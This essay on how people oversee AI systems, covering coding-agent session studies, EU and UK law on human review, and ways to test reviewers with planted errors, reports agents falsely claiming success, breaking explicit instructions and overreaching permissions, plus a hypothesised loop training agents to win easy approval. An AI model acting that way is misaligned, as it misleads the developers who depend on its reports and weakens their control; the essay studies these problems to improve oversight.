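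These are self-reports, and they are probably flattering. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved, though the testers were different people.

Interruptions followed a similar pattern in logs that Anthropic didn't collect. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The sessions cover eight coding agents, although about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. This shows that people react to what agents produce, but not necessarily that they watch the agents work, since a developer can tell that the password page is broken just by opening it.

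Both readings seem partly right, for different stages of the work. People pay attention to the plan and the result, and much less to the actions in between. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean preferring another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how much more careful users are with plans, but it shows that they don't approve everything by reflex.

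Supervising an agent only at the start and end of a task is sensible when the work can be undone. If the agent edits the wrong file, the developer can restore the old version after reading the finished change. But a review at the end comes too late if the agent deletes a customer database at step 30.

### How people review finished code

People have a growing amount of code to review this way. In the SWE-chat logs, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that users kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. In those sessions, 65% of the agent's code made it into the project, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could mean the agent's work suited the task better or that users checked it less carefully.

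A scanner also found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in code from the sessions that users left to the agent as in code that people wrote themselves. Lighter checking could explain the difference, but so could developers using agents for prototypes whose security they don't much care about.

Salerno and colleagues describe two studies of code review. In the first, Gao and colleagues found that developers merged changes with an AI co-author faster than changes written only by people, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Reviewers may not have looked closely, but the changes may also have been simple, or the developers who wrote them may have already checked them with the agent. In the second, an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model and changed how they read it, but didn't review it more thoroughly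 overall. Of all this research, the second study comes closest to testing the effect of a label, but its label only identified the code's author and didn't give the AI a role such as tool or assistant.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for complaints and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected that the agent had departed from what they asked for or meant. Some of the sessions come from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, so the two studies overlap. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by falsely claiming success. The logs show a fix for only 9% of the episodes, and about nine in ten of those fixes came after the developer explicitly corrected the agent.

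Human correction therefore helps, at least with the problems people notice. But the study includes only mistakes that a developer spotted and mentioned in the chat, so it can't show what share of all errors developers catch.

### The shortcuts developers take

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they check an agent's work. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

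People did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed actions it must never take, worked out a plan with it, and split large jobs into small ones that were easier to check. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent at work. The researchers suspect this was because the small jobs finished quickly, so people whose agents run for hours may behave differently.

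Reviewing the result was the hardest part, because the developers had to understand code they hadn't written. When they asked for a correction, they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. They saved time in four ways.

Many people treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done. If the plan looked right, they saw little need to follow the agent's steps, and one said "I don't care what it does in between." This works only if the agent keeps to the plan. In 38% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. They collected only episodes where something went wrong, so the figure isn't a failure rate for agents in general, but it does show that an agent can make a good plan and then ignore it.

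They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Suppose the developer wants reset links to expire after ten minutes, but the agent thinks the developer means ten hours. If the agent also writes the test, the test will check for ten hours and pass. One developer suggested that people could treat the code as "a complete black box" if they took full responsibility for the tests. That could save a lot of reading, but people would then have to check the tests as carefully as they used to check the code.

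The third habit was skimming the code, or the agent's explanation of it, for anything odd. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but is less likely to reveal a wrong number in a line that otherwise looks normal.

Finally, developers trusted agents in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to judge the work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers, but that agreement is reassuring only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

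Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for tests, which take little effort to run and catch many errors, but less so for unfamiliar code, where reviewers use the shortcut in place of knowledge they never had. One developer avoided shortcuts and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. The researchers didn't measure how many errors anyone missed, so the interviews show which shortcuts exist but not how much harm they do.

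### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually erodes people's ability to check their work properly, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People maintain these by doing the work themselves, but the agent now does most of it. As the agent improves, its supervisor becomes less prepared for the rare case that needs a person.

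The idea extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators and pilots. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking sustained AI use to loss of skill, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents in particular, they rely on developers' own accounts of boredom and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both the Mitchell and Dhanorkar papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

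This evidence covers three problems. Fatigue lowers attention during a long session, but a night's sleep may cure it. Unfamiliarity makes it hard to review code that somebody else wrote, even for a developer who could have written it. Loss of skill means the developer can no longer find errors they once could have found. Only the third fits the claim that oversight wears down the overseer over time, and the evidence on agents mostly concerns the other two. The developers in the interviews said their understanding of the agent's code was superficial, but nobody tested whether they had become worse programmers.

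In a study by Balepur and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues cite, students with coding agents did better at first on their tasks but understood the code less well. This is a reason to worry that people who are still learning may never gain the knowledge they need to supervise agents. It doesn't show that experienced people lose what they already know.

The premise that knowledge matters has better support. Among those of Anthropic's 400,000 sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of sessions with expert users ended with clear evidence of success, compared with 4% for novices. One weakness is that a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent rather than the other way round, which probably also helps a session succeed.

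Mitchell and colleagues' most far-reaching claim is that a feedback loop could develop. Tired users would approve more, developers would treat the approvals as signs of good work, and training would then favour agents whose confident summaries and simple plans make them easy to approve. Each step is plausible, and they cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but they don't show that the whole loop has happened with any agent.

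They also answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. That difference between search engines and agents is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users may be a sign of adaptation, though the evidence for that is weak.

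A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that using an explanation takes attention and judgement, and that no interface can fix a job with too many hours of approvals. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports both sides. Of the developers surveyed, 58% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, but 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information.

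Others expect well-aligned AI to make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that safety rules require oversight now. Mitchell and colleagues add that training on users' preferences won't produce such systems, because users like fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

Their remedies include regular work without AI, breaks, rotating people between tasks, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of whoever benefits from approval. They also propose automated checks for things that don't need human judgement, which fits the result with the dangerous commands, and suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's. Experiments by Agudo and colleagues give some support to recording a view first. A wrong AI rating harmed people's judgements less when they judged first, although the benefit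 was no longer clear once they had to confirm or modify the rating. Regular practice without AI addresses the loss of skill most directly, but it takes working time, and the paper doesn't test it with people who supervise agents.

### Three months with a redesigned interface

Eight tutors spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations, and each had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They called the task boring and tiring, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students.

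After about two months, Faas and colleagues made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, receive comments on their own feedback and message students. They also used the tutors' earlier feedback to change how the assistant behaved, mainly by making its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

The filter worked well because tutors could pick conversations that interested them. Sharing created "a sense of community", and tutors had already been passing anonymised conversations around privately. In the questionnaires, all but one of the tutors felt more competent at the task after the changes. However, all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before or less so, even though they liked the sharing. The researchers suggest that the new feature made tutors notice how little contact the task involved.

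The study had eight people, no comparison group and six changes at once, so nobody can tell which change had which effect. The end of term may also have affected the results, since the tutors were busy with their own courses. The study measured how the work felt and didn't count the assistant's errors, so it can't show whether happier tutors caught more of them. Because the university called the system a learning assistant throughout, the study also can't show whether that word affected anyone's checking.

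The tutors also didn't know exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave, a problem no filter could remove. It might give too much help or too little, and one tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and seeing it the opposite way in another. Some tutors began saving such conversations to ask the teaching assistants or other tutors what the standard was.

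## How to tell real human oversight from a formality

The university tutors could read any conversation and object to anything in it, but nobody had told them exactly what counted as a mistake. A single gap like this can turn a well-meant review into a formality. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: power over what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions. In an office, a reviewer therefore needs information, competence, time, authority to refuse, and a reason to use that authority.

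Suppose the department head who reviewed the budget is also hiring. An AI system has rejected 400 applicants, and no rejection goes out until she clicks "approve". The process has a named approver, but she may see only a score, such as 41 out of 100, and not the application behind it. Even if she can open the applications, she may not know which engineering certificates are equivalent. She may also have only one four-hour afternoon to review them all, which gives her 36 seconds per applicant.

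Her power to refuse can also be hollow. Perhaps reinstating an applicant only sends a request to the personnel department, which turns down nearly all such requests. Or perhaps she can reinstate anyone, but her bonus depends on filling the post by Friday and nobody asks about the good candidates she lost. Fixing one of these problems does little for the others. An extra week won't help her if all she can see is the score. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) similarly warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review can remain a formality when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

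### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems for sensitive purposes listed in the law's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The list doesn't include software that drafts a department's budget.

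The current oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

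None of this is binding yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for products to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

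Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 places the duty about automation bias on the provider, but the employer decides how many applications a reviewer gets and how tired she is. Article 26 requires employers and other organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should also oblige them to make reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as they control its causes. Neither article mentions time, unless "support" covers it, and neither gives the reviewer a reason to refuse anything.

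Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the "remain aware" requirement just by putting a warning in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Vicente and Matute's experiments support this view, since the same general warning worked much better in one experiment than in the next.

Enforcement will be difficult because one wrong approval can't prove automation bias, since careful people make mistakes too. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only workable proof, perhaps supported by time stamps that show how fast someone approved each decision.

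### Whether calling it an assistant avoids the rules

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor would not escape these duties by describing its recruitment software as an assistant that leaves every decision to a person. The draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding it can't make a system low-risk.

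The vendor's words do matter in one way, because sales material helps establish the system's intended purpose. The European Commission writes in its guidelines that a vendor can't rely on terms of service that exclude use in recruitment if its examples and product positioning promote that use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act.

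Providers can also exempt some systems with modest uses, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished, as long as they don't profile people. Software that puts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but software that scores applicants would not. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the exemption a gap, because people can over-rely on a system that merely "supports" them, and the rule on automation bias doesn't cover exempt systems. The draft guidelines narrow the gap for systems built from several parts, including AI agents. If the parts together materially influence decisions in a listed area, the European Commission would treat them as one high-risk system.

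#### Decisions based "solely" on automation

EU data protection law already applies and uses a different test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent.

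Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a decision can still count as "solely" automated when a person is nominally involved. An organisation can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

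In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The bank made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a score that was too low almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were concerned that applicants would otherwise have no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't be required to.

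So the law can treat a company as making a decision even when it supplies only assistance. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, this holds even if a bank employee has the power to decide differently, as long as the outcome depends decisively on the score. They also conclude that an organisation could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The SCHUFA test doesn't measure how well people review scores. A bank employee who studied every file and nearly always agreed with the score would produce much the same record as one who never opened a file. This flaw is less serious than it sounds, because Article 22 also protects people's ability to contest a decision, which they may want even when the score is right.

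The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, though ministers can specify cases that do or don't count. Under the older law, the UK's data regulator expected reviewers to weigh the recommendation actively, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

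The UK allows most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. An employer doesn't have to provide these particular safeguards to applicants if a human reviewer is meaningfully involved. Employers therefore still have a reason to call their AI an assistant, even if the name alone wouldn't prove to a court that a reviewer was meaningfully involved.

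### How a reviewer can make matters worse

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's bad decisions, but research suggests people mostly can't. The policies therefore give little protection, but they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the human overseer. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the economics researcher Johannes Walter as saying that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

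Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the decision is suitable for one and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency would need democratic approval.

Green's claim about people's abilities has a lot of support, but it is too strong if it means design makes no difference. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people working with the weaker model made fewer mistakes when it showed evidence for each option than when it recommended one. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what governments would do without a human reviewer. Some would drop the algorithm, while others might run it with nobody watching.

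*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to the reviewer after an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for the failure, which protects the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and years of automated flying had given them little practice at that. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only pilot error leaves out how the automation had shaped their job.

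The manager with 400 applicants is in a similar position. Her signature can reassure everyone before anything goes wrong. If a rejected applicant sues, the log will show that she approved the rejection, but perhaps not that she had 36 seconds to do it. The bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that outsiders would be quick to blame her.

### Setting the terms before the AI acts

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these reviewers failed because they lacked something an employer could have given them. That reply is convincing for the manager, who could get the full applications and a week to read them, but less so for someone supervising an AI agent that takes dozens of actions an hour.

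Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern can come too late. They propose that the supervisor do more of the work in advance. In their example, an agent handles correspondence for a professor who leads a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the declined requests are theirs. The professor would object to this pattern, but she couldn't have found it by checking any single refusal.

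Under anticipatory oversight, she would write what the paper calls a normative agenda before the agent starts. It covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and the situations in which it must stop and ask her. After the agent has acted, she reads the record of what it did, notices the missing students, and adds that supervising them takes priority over talking to journalists. The agent then works under the revised agenda, and she inspects the results again.

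Human oversight is more than a formality only if the agenda includes reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, the person inspecting the records can understand them, and her revisions change what the agent does. A log of a million correct justifications would be inadequate if nobody could read it.

Baum and colleagues' proposal also partly answers Elish by separating being answerable from being blameworthy. The professor owes the neglected students an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If she wrote a reasonable agenda and the software ignored it, the provider has to answer for that failure. This is a fairer way to assign responsibility, but it depends on employers and courts keeping explanation and blame apart, which they fail to do in a moral crumple zone.

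Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records could become a formality that satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. They say their conditions make this easier to identify but don't prevent it. Their argument is philosophical, and the closest experiment is discouraging, since permission rules that people wrote in advance stopped less overreach than the alternatives. But those people never went through several rounds of inspection and revision, which Baum and colleagues rely on most.

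The paper's conclusion is closer to Green's position than its optimism suggests. It says organisations should put off using a high-risk agent if anticipatory oversight is necessary and the conditions for that oversight can't be met, and that current agents don't seem to meet them. Green and Baum's group would both want evidence that oversight works before the system goes live.

### Measuring whether the review works

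People usually have the approval rate, but that number alone isn't enough to tell real oversight from a formality. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and a reviewer approves 99% of them, overriding 100. The table shows four ways this could turn out.

| AI decisions that are wrong | How the reviewer overrides | Overrides that are right | AI errors caught | AI errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
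| 100 (1%) | Exactly the wrong ones | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 100 (1%) | Mostly wrong ones | 60% | 60% | 40 |
| 100 (1%) | At random | 1% | 1% | 99 |
| 500 (5%) | Only wrong ones, but too few | 100% | 20% | 400 |

The reviewer in the first row is perfect. The one in the third row does more harm than good, because the 100 random overrides fix about one error and spoil about 99 correct decisions. The reviewer in the last row makes only correct overrides but still misses four in five errors. Any reviewer who approves 99% of decisions when 5% are wrong can catch at most 20% of the errors. Someone can therefore detect a failure from the approval rate, but only if they know the error rate.

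#### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches is to plant some. Airports test security staff this way, using X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Anthropic's test of coding agents used planted commands, which showed far more about users' attention than their approval rate did.

The employer could add invented candidates to the 400 applicants, each marked as rejected by the AI for lacking a certificate that the application plainly lists. If the manager approves one of these rejections, no real person loses a job. The employer should also add invented candidates whose rejections are correct, because a manager who reinstated everyone would catch every planted error.

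The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. The workers in the study by Beck and colleagues were much better at catching apparent typing mistakes than errors that required knowledge of the rules, so a test made of typing mistakes would overstate how well they catch errors in general. Planting too many errors would also inflate the result, because people find targets more easily when targets are common. But a test with few errors is imprecise. A manager who catches six planted errors out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If she catches 30 out of 50, the range narrows to about 46% to 72%. An employer can plant 50 errors without crowding any one batch by spreading them over several months.

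#### Time and workload

Review time is easier to measure, because most software already records it. If a proper check takes three minutes, 400 applications need 20 hours. An employer who schedules one afternoon for the job can know in advance that most applications won't be checked properly.

The employer should test the three-minute figure, though, rather than guess. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were usually right after about 20 seconds on each CV, even without an AI, so 36 seconds may be more reasonable than it sounds. The employer could give several people different amounts of time and see where their catch rate on planted errors stops rising. Even then, review time is more useful for spotting a bad review than for confirming a good one, since someone can leave an application open while answering email.

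#### Whether overrides are right, and whether they last

To judge the overrides, someone else can decide a sample of the same cases without seeing what the AI or the reviewer chose. The sample should also include approvals, because they contain the AI errors that the reviewer missed. If 1% of approved decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 approvals will contain only about three errors, which is one reason to plant errors deliberately as well.

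People often disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider counts a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the shortlist fails. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer who approves the list may have good reasons. An auditor who counted that approval as a missed error would be measuring whether the reviewer agreed with the provider's rule. Recording the reviewer's reasons helps. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a field where reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. The field would lose its value if reviewers pasted in the same sentence every time.

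An employer should also track what happens after an override. If the personnel department reverses nine in ten of the manager's reinstatements without giving a reason, she has no real authority, even if every reinstatement was correct. If colleagues who override the AI get worse performance reviews for being slow, she has a reason not to override it.

Turning any of this into a quota would be a mistake. A firm worried about its 99% approval rate could order reviewers to override at least 5% of the AI's decisions. A reviewer with 36 seconds per applicant could meet that target by overriding the decision on every twentieth name, and the firm's records would then make it look as if the reviewer often disagreed with the AI.
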